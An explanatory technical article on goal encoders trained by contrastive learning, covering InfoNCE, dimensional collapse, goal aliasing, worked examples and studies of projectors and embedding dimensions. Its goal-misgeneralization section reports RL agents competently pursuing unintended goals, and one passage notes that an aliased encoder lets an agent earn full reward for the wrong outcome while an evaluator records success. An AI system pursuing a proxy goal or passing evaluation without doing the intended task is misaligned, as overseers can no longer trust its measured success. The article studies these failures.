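# Dimensional collapse and goal aliasing in contrastively learned goal encoders

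## How a learned embedding tells an agent its goal

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single agent to reach many goals, with the goal supplied as an input each time the agent acts. In a simple system, the input may be a pair of coordinates. When the goal is a photograph or a sentence, engineers usually add a neural network called a goal encoder, which turns the goal into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers). This vector is called the goal embedding, and some or all of the agent uses it instead of the original goal.

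Many goal encoders are trained by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs of items from non-matching ones. This often works well, but the encoder may leave some of its dimensions unused, which researchers call dimensional collapse. It may also map two different goals to the same vector, or to vectors so close together that the rest of the agent cannot tell them apart. This is called goal aliasing, and it can cause an otherwise competent agent to reach a goal other than the one it was given.

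### One arm, many targets

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a chosen spot on a table. The state, s, consists of the angles and velocities of the arm's joints and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. An action, a, is a small movement of the gripper. The goal, g, is the target spot for the box, and an attempt succeeds if the box finishes within 7 centimetres of it. The learned policy, π(a | s, g), is a function that takes the current state and the goal and returns an action, so the same network pushes the box to a different spot when g changes.

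The arm receives a reward of −1 at every step on which the box is not at the goal, and 0 when it is. An untrained arm almost never gets the box to the goal, so nearly every attempt produces the same run of −1s and gives the arm nothing to learn from. The algorithm makes these failures useful by storing each one a second time with a different goal. If the goal was the left edge of the table and the box slid to the right edge, the algorithm stores the attempt as a failure under the original goal, then again as a success, as though the right edge had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare this to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right side but would have gone in if the net had been further to the right.

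Such relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the arm picks but not how the box slides. However, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that an agent actually heading for the substitute goal would generally have acted differently, so the learning algorithm must be able to learn from behaviour other than its own. With relabelling, the arm learned to push, slide and pick up objects almost perfectly, while the same algorithm without it solved none of the three tasks. The best substitute goals were states that the same trajectory reached later.

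A spot on a table needs no encoder because three coordinates describe it completely, but a photograph of the table with the box in place does need one. *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) notes that comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, because two nearly identical arrangements of objects can produce very different images. A useful goal encoder should therefore keep the position of the box and discard irrelevant details such as shadows. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) offers one principled way to choose what to keep, which is to describe a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every other state. This description is provably enough for acting optimally. Contrastive training gives no such guarantee in advance, and the information it keeps depends on which comparisons it makes.

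### Contrastive learning, with one batch by hand

A contrastive learner needs positive pairs, which are two items that belong together, and negatives, which are items that do not belong with a given item. For photographs, a positive pair is usually two altered copies of the same picture. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to agents in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their positive pair joins a state and action with a state reached later in the same trajectory, and they sample near-future states more often than distant ones. The negatives are states from elsewhere in the data. The network learns to recognise the positive pairs, so relabelling each action with states it led to is now the whole training task.

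Two networks do the work. One turns a state and action into a vector φ(s,a), and the other is the goal encoder, which turns a goal into ψ(g). The critic, the function that scores how well an action in a state leads to a goal, is here the inner product φ(s,a)·ψ(g): multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The training loss that matters most in what follows is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced for speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. For a batch of N pairs it reads

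$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f_{ij}}\big|_{j=i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f_{ij}}},\qquad f_{ij}=\phi(s_i,a_i)\cdot\psi(g_j)$$

Here sᵢ and aᵢ are the state and action of pair i, and gᵢ is their true partner, the state that trajectory went on to reach. The other goals in the batch, gⱼ with j ≠ i, serve as negatives. fᵢⱼ is the score the critic gives to action i and goal j, and log is the natural logarithm. The numerator uses the score of the true partner, and the denominator sums over all the goals in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the two networks together assign to the true partner, and L is small when that probability is close to 1 throughout the batch. L is an ordinary classification loss in which the choices are the goals in the batch.

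This example uses three pushes of the box and two-dimensional vectors. A push to the left has φ = (2, 0), and its trajectory ends with the box at the left edge, for which ψ = (1, 0). A push away from the arm has φ = (0, 2) and ends at the far edge, with ψ = (0, 1). A push to the right has φ = (−2, 0) and ends at the right edge, with ψ = (−1, 0). The critic's scores are as follows.

| Push | Score: left edge | Score: far edge | Score: right edge | Probability of true partner | Loss |
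|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the left | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Away | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| To the right | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

For the push to the left, the exponentials of the scores are 7.389, 1 and 0.135, which sum to 8.524. Dividing 7.389 by this sum gives 0.867, whose negative logarithm is 0.143. The average loss over the three pushes is L ≈ 0.18. Guessing would give each candidate a probability of one third and a loss of log 3, about 1.10. Training gradually adjusts both networks to lower L, which turns the vectors of true partners towards each other and those of negatives away.

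The training loss and the way the score is computed vary between methods. The main method of Eysenbach and colleagues judges each pair separately as real or random instead of choosing among candidates, and they derive the InfoNCE version as an alternative. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) use InfoNCE in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, but compute the score from the distance between the two vectors instead of their inner product. In each case, an optimally trained critic gives a higher score when the action is more likely to lead to the goal, relative to how common that goal is in the data.

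### How the embedding reaches the agent's behaviour

The goal embedding reaches the agent most directly through the policy network, which takes the state concatenated with the embedding and returns an action. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, report that every goal-representation method they know of combines the two in this way. If two goals share an embedding, the policy receives the same input for both in any given state, so it must behave the same way. Training the policy for longer cannot fix this unless the encoder changes.

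An embedding can also steer an agent without being an input to the policy. In the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues, the policy takes the state and the goal itself, and the goal encoder is part of the critic. During training, the critic scores the policy's actions, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise those scores. On a benchmark in which a simulated ant-like robot has to cross mazes after learning only from recorded data, policies trained with the help of a contrastive critic beat every other method in the comparison on five of six tasks. If the encoder merges two goals, the policy still receives them as different inputs, but the critic gives any action the same score under both, so training pushes the policy towards the same behaviour for both.

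The last way an embedding can tell an agent its goal is through the test for success. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a goal as an embedding paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. When that function compares embeddings, the encoder determines what counts as reaching the goal. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, the reward rises as the embedding of the current camera image gets closer to that of the goal image, though the encoder learned by compressing images rather than by contrast. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes a contrastive version that uses CLIP, an encoder trained on matching images and captions. The reward is the cosine similarity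 (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length one) between the embedding of the camera image and the embedding of the written goal.

Aliasing is a particular problem here because the agent collects full reward for the wrong outcome, and anyone who evaluates it with the same embedding will record a success. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes rewarding robots for ending up near the embeddings of known successes. It states that its score is not a calibrated probability of success, and it includes plans for extra camera views when a single view cannot distinguish success from a near miss.

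### Collapse and aliasing

In complete collapse, every input receives the same embedding, while in dimensional collapse the embeddings vary along only a few of the available dimensions. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, showed that negatives prevent complete collapse but not dimensional collapse. The worked batch illustrates why negatives prevent complete collapse. If all three goals had the same vector, each push would score the same against every candidate, and the loss would stay at 1.10, no better than guessing.

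Dimensional collapse is harder to spot from single coordinates than complete collapse is. *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) links complete collapse to vanishing variance and dimensional collapse to strong correlation between the axes. For example, if three goals are embedded at (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1), both coordinates vary, but they are always equal, so the points lie on a line and one of the two dimensions is redundant. The three goals are still distinct, so an agent that reads these vectors can tell which goal it has.

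Goal aliasing occurs when different goals have the same embedding. Suppose the table holds a red box and a blue box, and the encoder records only where the box in question should go. "Red box at the left edge" and "blue box at the left edge" then have the same vector. Counting dimensions would not reveal the problem, because the embeddings of thousands of goals would still spread across the whole plane.

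Dimensional collapse can cause goal aliasing. If the lost dimension was the only one that recorded some difference between goals, then goals that differ only in that respect get the same embedding. For example, projecting positions on a table onto the left–right axis maps the near left and far left corners to the same point. But the lost dimension may have carried no useful information, so collapse does not always cause aliasing. Aliasing can also occur in an embedding that uses all its dimensions.

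Aliasing can raise the training loss. In the worked batch, moving the embedding of the right edge onto (0, 1), where the far edge already lies, lowers the probability of the true partner to 0.47 for both the push away and the push to the right, and raises the average loss from 0.18 to 0.59. No change to the φ vectors can bring either probability above one half, because each push's true partner always scores the same as the other goal. InfoNCE therefore penalizes aliasing, but only in batches where both goals appear. If the red box and the blue box are never candidates for the same action, nothing in the loss directly separates their embeddings.

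A speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues suggests how much the choice of negatives can affect what an encoder learns. They trained an encoder to pick out the next stretch of sound from a set of candidates, where the wrong candidates were the negatives. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use the encoder's output to identify which of 41 speech sounds was present. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from a mix of speakers and included parts of the current recording, but 57.3% when the current recording was excluded. This is probably because the encoder could then reject many negatives by the speaker's voice alone, so training gave it less pressure to represent the speech sounds. Excluding the current recording lowered accuracy much less when all the negatives came from the same speaker, which fits this explanation.

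Two goal embeddings can cause errors even if they are not identical. *Value as Memory* (2026), a paper on robot policies, uses the term soft aliasing for inputs that look almost alike to the policy but call for different actions. Its argument concerns states but also applies to goals. Suppose that moving the policy's input by a distance ε changes its output by at most L·ε, where the constant L is the policy's sensitivity (unrelated to the loss above). If two inputs are ε apart and require outputs that differ by Δ, the policy cannot get both right when L·ε is smaller than Δ. With L = 5, ε = 0.01 and Δ = 1, for instance, the outputs can differ by at most 0.05 when they should differ by 1, so by the triangle inequality at least one of them is off by 0.475 or more. Whether two embeddings are too close to tell apart therefore depends on the policy network as well as the embeddings, since a more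 sensitive policy might separate the same two vectors.

### Competent arrival at the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent in unfamiliar conditions stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. This differs from a failure in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Under its formal definition, the agent earns low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour there looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of a policy not optimised for anything.

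*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two tests that show the contrast in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the partner and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by standing still. The reward had been correct throughout training, so a faulty specification did not cause this failure.

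An agent can learn the wrong goal when training seldom separates the intended goal from an easier stand-in. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a formal result based on this condition. In one of the video games that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem.

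Their maze experiment comes closest to showing an agent that fails to distinguish two goals. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze, and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked its way. If the designers wanted it to reach lines, it was competently pursuing the wrong goal. However, the agent received only pixels and a reward, with no goal input and therefore no contrastive goal encoder, so the experiment is evidence about goal misgeneralization, not goal aliasing. Merging two goals in an encoder is one possible cause of such behaviour, but whether the agent then reliably reaches the wrong goal depends on how the rest of the agent uses the shared vector.

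The preference for colour over shape in agents of this type also varies with the random seed and the colours used. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. Among 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and navigated just as well. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. They suggest that because yellow appears in both the red and the green channel of the image, each agent comes to rely on one or the other more or less arbitrarily. This explanation is far from a perfect fit, and some results were odd. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to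 a yellow line.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in mazes they designed, where shape tended to guide the agents' choices more than colour did. When Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent favoured in about 90% of held-out pairs, although nothing in training had required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently.

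## Why contrastive training leaves dimensions unused: the ImageNet study

Negatives push embeddings apart, so we might expect them to spread the embeddings over every available dimension. Jing and colleagues tested this in 2021, after researchers had already seen dimensional collapse in methods that train without negatives. They used SimCLR, a contrastive method whose positive pairs are altered copies of the same photograph, such as cropped or recoloured ones. They trained it for 100 epochs (complete passes through the training data) on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

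They then computed the 128-dimensional embeddings zᵢ of the photographs in ImageNet's validation set, and the covariance matrix of these embeddings,

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^{T}$$

where N is the number of photographs and z̄ is the mean embedding. The singular values of C are the variances of the embeddings along 128 perpendicular directions. If SimCLR used all its dimensions, every one of these values would be well above zero. Instead, a number of them dropped to practically zero, so the embeddings filled only part of the space available to them.

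The singular values cannot be used to determine what information the network lost, or whether it fails to distinguish any two photographs. Dimensional collapse persists in SimCLR, and *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) reduced it only by adding a penalty that pulls the embeddings towards an even spread over a sphere.

Jing and colleagues offered two explanations, one based on the training pairs and the other on the network.

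### Features that vary within a pair

The explanation based on training pairs starts from an encoder that is a single matrix W, which maps an input x to an embedding z = Wx. The critic's score for two items is minus half the squared distance between their embeddings. When the embeddings have length one, this score ranks candidates exactly as the inner product does.

The argument is easiest to follow with one input feature and one weight, w. Let dᵢᵢ be the difference in that feature between item i and its true partner, and dᵢⱼ the difference between item i and negative j. The InfoNCE loss for item i is then

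$$L_i=\tfrac12 w^2 d_{ii}^2+\log\sum_{j}e^{-\frac12 w^2 d_{ij}^2}$$

where the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives. Training moves w downhill on this loss. With very small steps, differentiating gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w\Big[\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,d_{ij}^2-(1-\alpha_{ii})\,d_{ii}^2\Big]$$

where t is training time and αᵢⱼ is the probability that the encoder currently assigns to candidate j. The weights αᵢⱼ of the negatives add up to 1 − αᵢᵢ, which is also the weight on the partner's term. The sign of the bracket therefore depends on a simple comparison: w grows if the item differs more from its negatives than from its partner, and shrinks if it differs more from its partner.

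With many features and a whole batch, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\hat\Sigma_0-\hat\Sigma_1$$

Here Σ̂₀ is the weighted covariance of the data, computed from differences between unrelated items, and Σ̂₁ is the weighted covariance of differences within positive pairs. If X stayed fixed, the solution would be W(t) = W(0)exp(Xt), so the weights along each eigenvector of X would grow or shrink exponentially.

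Suppose a feature has a data variance of 1 and a within-pair variance of 2. Then X is 1 − 2 = −1, and the feature's weight decays as exp(−t), falling below 1% of its starting value by t = 5. If the within-pair variance is 0.5 instead, X is 0.5, and the weight grows as exp(0.5t), reaching about twelve times its starting value by t = 5.

In real training X changes, because the probabilities depend on W. As αᵢᵢ, the probability assigned to the true partner, approaches 1, both covariances shrink towards zero and the weights stop changing. The probabilities also give the most weight to negatives whose embeddings lie close to the item's own. A feature that separates otherwise similar items is therefore more likely to survive than one that only separates items that are already very different.

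Jing and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with 16 input features, in which partners differed by random noise in eight of them. When the noise was strong, some singular values of W fell to zero, as the theory predicts.

This kind of collapse can be useful, because a feature that varies a lot within pairs is a poor guide to which items belong together. It becomes a problem when a later task needs that feature. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of classifying cat breeds by coat colour with an encoder trained on pairs of recoloured copies of the same photograph. When the pairs come from trajectories, the encoder may lose features that change over time. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for instance, it can learn the walls and ignore the boxes.

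A linear encoder is a severe simplification, and Jing and colleagues noted that "strong" variation within pairs would be more complicated to define for a nonlinear encoder. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for encoders of unlimited capacity in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. In their setting, each item has two groups of underlying factors, u and v, which together form a point on a sphere. Paired items share u exactly but differ in v, while negatives come from anywhere on the sphere.

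An encoder that reproduces both groups faithfully does not minimize the loss, because multiplying v by a number slightly below 1 and then rescaling the vector to length one lowers it. A small change of this kind brings partners closer together, which lowers the loss in proportion to the size of the change. It also spreads the embeddings less evenly, but this raises the loss only in proportion to the square of that size. A larger network cannot fix this, since shrinking v slightly would still lower the loss. The theorem shows only that some shrinking lowers the loss, not that v disappears altogether.

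Zaliaduonis and colleagues found large distortion in experiments on synthetic data. They placed items on an ordinary sphere, turned them into observations in five different ways, and measured how much of the variance in the true coordinates a linear map could recover from the embeddings. When partners varied in every coordinate, the map recovered at least 99% for all five kinds of observation. When partners always shared the first coordinate, it recovered between 5% and 13% for three kinds, 25% for a fourth, and 72% for the fifth, where results varied widely between runs.

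Drawing negatives that shared the partners' common coordinate brought all five to between 60% and 65%. Negatives from the current recording had helped in a similar way in van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiment. Designing the encoder to invert the process that generated the data recovered at least 88%, but engineers rarely know that process unless the data is synthetic.

### Weak directions lag in deeper networks

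The explanation based on the network applies even when partners are so similar that every eigenvalue of X is positive. In that case, an encoder with a single matrix W does not collapse, but one that multiplies two matrices, z = W₂W₁x, still can.

A matrix stretches its input by different factors, called singular values, along different perpendicular directions. Jing and colleagues proved that training aligns the two layers, so that the output directions of W₁ come to match the input directions of W₂. Each direction then passes through both layers without mixing with the others. If its singular values in the two layers are σ₁ and σ₂, they change as

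$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=g\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=g\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

where g = vᵀXv for the input direction v, and is larger the more the direction helps to tell partners from negatives. Each singular value grows in proportion to itself and to the square of its counterpart in the other layer. Strong directions therefore speed up while weak ones hardly move.

For example, suppose X is fixed and two directions are equally useful, with g = 1 for both, but one starts with a singular value of 0.5 in both layers and the other with 0.1. By t = 1.9, the stronger direction's singular value has reached 2.24 in each layer, while the weaker one's has risen only to 0.102. The whole encoder stretches its input along each direction by σ₁σ₂, so the ratio of the stronger direction's stretch to the weaker one's has grown from 25 to 1 to about 480 to 1. In a one-layer encoder with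 the same X, both directions would have grown by the same factor, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

In real training, this growth is limited because X shrinks as the encoder gets better at its task. But that can also keep the weak direction weak, because once the strong directions are enough to pick out the true partners, training does little to develop the rest. In a simulation with two 16-by-16 matrices, the smallest singular values stayed far below the others and the embeddings lost dimensions, even though the variation within pairs was small.

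An encoder can therefore lose useful information just because of its initial weights, and two encoders trained on the same data might lose different information. How far this holds in practice is less certain, because the proof covers linear layers with distinct singular values, and randomly initialised layers align only in groups of directions.

The negatives do not push the embeddings back into the empty dimensions because each push on an embedding points along the difference between two embeddings. If all the embeddings lie in a plane, so do all the pushes. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (2025) makes this precise by identifying dimensional collapse as a stationary point of InfoNCE, where the gradient is zero. The paper also links collapse to large learning rates, which can make the repulsion between negatives overshoot and shift the mean of all the embeddings.

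The push also weakens as embeddings become more alike, which is when it is most needed. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) points out that all the negatives then become equally hard to reject, and the loss no longer favours any direction for separating them. In the paper's experiments with a small image network, the effective rank of the embeddings (a count of the dimensions in use) depended on the batch size. Adding an explicit penalty against collapse raised classification accuracy from 51.6% to 55.0%.

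Training does not always end in a collapsed state. *Dynamics Over Landscape* (2025) argues that the loss has many poor stationary points, and that the network's architecture and random starting weights determine whether training avoids them. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) show that a similar competition between growth and decay in each direction occurs in methods without negatives.

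### The projector and DirectCLR

The SimCLR network has two parts. A large image encoder produces a vector of 2,048 numbers, called the representation. A small network called the projector then turns this into the 128-dimensional embedding used to compute the loss. After training, engineers usually discard the projector and use the representation. The singular values that dropped to zero in the main experiment were those of the embedding, which is usually discarded along with the projector.

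Jing and colleagues also trained SimCLR without a projector, so that the loss acted directly on the representation, and the representation collapsed too. To measure the damage, they trained a linear classifier on each representation and recorded how often it classified photographs correctly.

| Projector during training | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rotations and reflections | 52.2 |
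| Linear and diagonal, trainable | 60.2 |
| Linear, trainable | 61.1 |
| Linear, fixed at low rank | 62.3 |
| Linear and diagonal, fixed at low rank (DirectCLR) | 62.7 |
| Two layers, nonlinear | 66.5 |

The study's own method, DirectCLR, follows from the theory of two-layer networks. In that theory, training aligns neighbouring layers, so a linear projector doesn't need to rotate its input and a diagonal matrix should work about as well. In the theory, training also drives the projector towards low rank, so engineers can fix it at low rank from the start. Together these steps make the projector unnecessary, so DirectCLR feeds only the first few coordinates of the representation to the loss.

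The remaining coordinates still carry useful information because the loss trains every channel of the input to the image encoder's last block, and a shortcut copies that input to the representation.

DirectCLR did slightly better than a trainable linear projector but clearly worse than a nonlinear one, and Jing and colleagues acknowledged that their theory could not fully explain why nonlinear projectors work. Chaudhry offers an explanation based on the curvature of the loss. Under certain assumptions, a smooth nonlinear projector makes a collapsed state unstable, so a small disturbance is enough for training to leave it. A linear projector does not create this instability, and it can also pass its own low rank back to the encoder.

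In Chaudhry's experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, rotating a picture produced a spread about 22 times smaller in the projector's output than in the representation. A linear classifier reached 52% accuracy on the representation but only 38% on the projector's output. Much of the information loss occurred in the projector.

Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found that removing the projector caused a sharp loss of dimensions in the encoder's last layer but hardly changed the layer before it. This held on three sets of photographs. They conclude that collapse mainly affects whichever layer feeds the loss, which is the encoder's last layer when there is no projector. Regularising only the weights of the encoder's last layer improved SimCLR's accuracy by more than one percentage point on a 100-class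 subset of ImageNet.

This matters for goal encoders because the critic φ(s,a)·ψ(g) feeds the goal embedding directly into the contrastive loss, with no projector to discard after training. If the findings on photographs carry over, an agent that takes ψ(g) as input gets its goal from the layer where dimensional collapse is worst. Engineers could give the policy the output of an earlier layer instead, but the critic would still score its actions using ψ(g).

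### From a lost dimension to merged goals

A small example shows how losing dimensions can merge goals. Suppose a building has four goals, A1 and A2 in room A and B1 and B2 in room B. Each goal has an action that leads towards it, and the critic should give the following scores.

| Action leads to | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| A2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| B1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
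| B2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

A place scores 2 with itself, 1 with the other place in its room, and −1 with each place in the other room. The matrix of these scores has eigenvalues 5, 1, 1 and 1. The eigenvector for 5 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the rooms. The other three eigenvectors are (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates the places in room A; (0, 0, 1, −1), which separates the places in room B; and (1, 1, 1, 1), which adds the same amount to every score and so doesn't change the InfoNCE loss.

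With all four dimensions, the encoder can reproduce the matrix exactly. If it keeps only the direction with the largest eigenvalue, A1 and A2 both have the embedding 1.12, and B1 and B2 both have −1.12. Every score within a room becomes 1.25, and every score between rooms becomes −1.25. Because goals in the same room share an embedding, an agent that relies on these embeddings can find the right room but cannot tell which place in it is the goal.

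Training might stop there because the room direction alone achieves about 60% of the possible improvement in loss, even though it does not separate any goal from its neighbour. Guessing among the four goals gives an InfoNCE loss of 1.39. Using only the room direction lowers it to 0.77, and using all four dimensions lowers it to 0.38.

Two dimensions may or may not be enough to separate all four goals. Adding the direction (1, −1, 1, −1), which is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, separates them by putting them at the corners of a rectangle. Adding (1, −1, 0, 0) instead separates A1 from A2 but leaves B1 and B2 merged. Counting dimensions would not distinguish these two encoders, because both use two.

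### How many dimensions do goals need?

In principle, two dimensions are enough to distinguish any number of goals. If n goal embeddings are spaced evenly around a unit circle, and the action that leads to each goal has a φ vector pointing in the same direction as that goal's embedding, then the correct goal scores 1 and its nearest neighbours score cos(2π/n), so the correct goal always scores highest.

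However, the gap between the correct goal's score and its neighbours' scores shrinks quickly as the number of goals, n, grows. With 10 goals the neighbours score 0.81, and with 100 goals they score 0.998. For large n the gap is about 2π²/n², so multiplying the number of goals by ten divides the gap by about 100.

The encoder can compensate by making the φ vectors longer. With 100 goals, however, φ would need a length of about 1,500 for the critic to assign the correct goal 20 times the probability of a neighbouring one, and a small error in the direction of φ could then change which goal the critic rates most likely. Neighbouring goals are also only 0.063 apart, so a policy that reads the embeddings with a sensitivity of 5, as in the earlier example of soft aliasing, can vary its action by at most 0.31 between them. Losing dimensions can therefore make goals hard to tell apart even when their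 embeddings are still distinct.

A result from 2025 about search engines might seem to set a stricter limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied systems that turn queries and documents into vectors of length one and return the documents with the highest inner products. They asked how many dimensions, d, such a system needs if some query must exist for every possible set of k documents out of n. Each document in the chosen set must also outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. They proved that

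$$d\ \ge\ \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where the binomial coefficient in the numerator is the number of possible sets.

The proof bounds how many queries fit in the space. If two queries must return different sets, some document belongs only to the first set and another only to the second. The two queries must rank these documents in opposite orders, each by a gap of at least 2γ, which is possible only if the query vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes limits the number of queries to (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, which rearranges to the formula.

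With a million documents and γ = 0.1, embeddings must have at least 425 dimensions to return every possible set of 100 documents, and at least 3,296 to return every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096.

An agent with one goal at a time corresponds to k = 1. There are then only n possible sets, and the formula requires six dimensions for a million goals at the same margin. The theorem alone therefore does not seriously limit single goals. It would matter more for an agent that had to accept instructions naming any combination of acceptable targets.

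A single action often leads towards several goals, so the critic does have to give high scores to sets of goals. But the theorem assumes that every set of size k must be available. A push to the left, for example, brings the box closer to a cluster of neighbouring spots, but no push brings it closer to an arbitrary hundred spots scattered over the table.

The formula gives only a lower bound on the number of dimensions needed. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed how many are sufficient. If any positive margin will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough, however many documents there are. For single goals that means three: the two dimensions of the circle, plus one that allows a fixed threshold of zero to separate the correct goal from the rest. The margin they guarantee for this arrangement also shrinks in proportion to 1/n². To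 come close to the best margin possible in any number of dimensions, it is enough for the dimensions to grow in proportion to k log n, so few extra dimensions are needed as the number of goals grows.

Training may not find these arrangements, though. Weller and colleagues dropped the encoder and used InfoNCE to adjust the vectors themselves, so only the loss and the number of dimensions could limit the result. They needed more than 18 dimensions to return every pair out of 100 documents, although their formula requires only four. Bangachev and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a sigmoid loss, which judges separately whether each document matches each query. Training with this loss needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

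They suggest this is because the vectors that minimise the sigmoid loss are exactly those that separate matches from non-matches with a margin, which is not true of InfoNCE. Eysenbach and colleagues' main method also classifies each pair separately, so it might share this advantage, but the experiment used sets of documents and freely adjustable vectors, not goals and a trained encoder.

If a goal encoder with dozens of dimensions merges single goals, its training is therefore a more likely cause than a lack of space. Similarly, *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that trained search systems often perform far below what the arrangement of their document vectors would allow.

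## What contrastive reinforcement learning keeps apart and what it merges

Contrastive reinforcement learning takes its training pairs from an agent's own trajectories, so the goals that the encoder learns to tell apart depend on what the agent did while collecting its data. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues is simple enough that we can work out which goals an ideal encoder could merge, and then compare real training with that ideal.

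### The algorithm step by step

The agent stores its trajectories in a buffer of up to a million steps. Training then repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of 256 state–action pairs from the buffer.
2. Draw a positive goal for each pair, by picking a random number of steps and taking the state that the trajectory reached that many steps later. With the usual discount of γ = 0.99, each additional step is 1% less likely than the one before. Half of the positives lie within 69 steps, and the average is 100.
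3. Score every pair against every goal in the batch with φ(s,a)·ψ(g), where both vectors have 64 dimensions. This gives 65,536 scores, of which 256 belong to true partners and the rest to negatives. Adjust both encoders to raise the first kind and lower the second.
4. Draw states and unrelated goals from the buffer, let the policy propose an action for each, and adjust the policy to raise the critic's score.
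5. Let the agent act with the new policy, and add its trajectories to the buffer.

Step 4 uses random goals because the policy learned poorly when goals came from the same trajectory's future. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that those future goals are mostly easy to reach.

### What the ideal critic computes

Let p(g | s,a) be the probability that step 2 draws g as the positive goal for state s and action a. This is the occupancy of g, the discounted probability that the agent visits g later. Let p(g) be the probability of drawing g as a negative. The main version of the method classifies each pair separately as real or random, and its training maximises the following quantity for each s, a and g.

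$$p(g\mid s,a)\,\log\sigma(f)+p(g)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(f)\big),\qquad \sigma(f)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

Here f is the critic's score and σ(f) is the probability it assigns to the pair being real. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p(g | s,a)(1 − σ(f)) = p(g)σ(f). Since σ(f)/(1 − σ(f)) equals eᶠ, the ideal critic is

$$f^*(s,a,g)=\log\frac{p(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

This assumes equal numbers of positives and negatives. Having 255 negatives for each positive subtracts log 255 from every score, which changes no comparison.

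For example, suppose the box is at the left edge in 10% of all goals drawn from the buffer, in 40% of those drawn after a push to the left, and in 5% of those drawn after a push to the right. The ideal scores for that goal are log(0.40/0.10) ≈ 1.39 for the push to the left and log(0.05/0.10) ≈ −0.69 for the push to the right. Because p(g) is the same for both actions, the action with the higher occupancy always gets the higher score.

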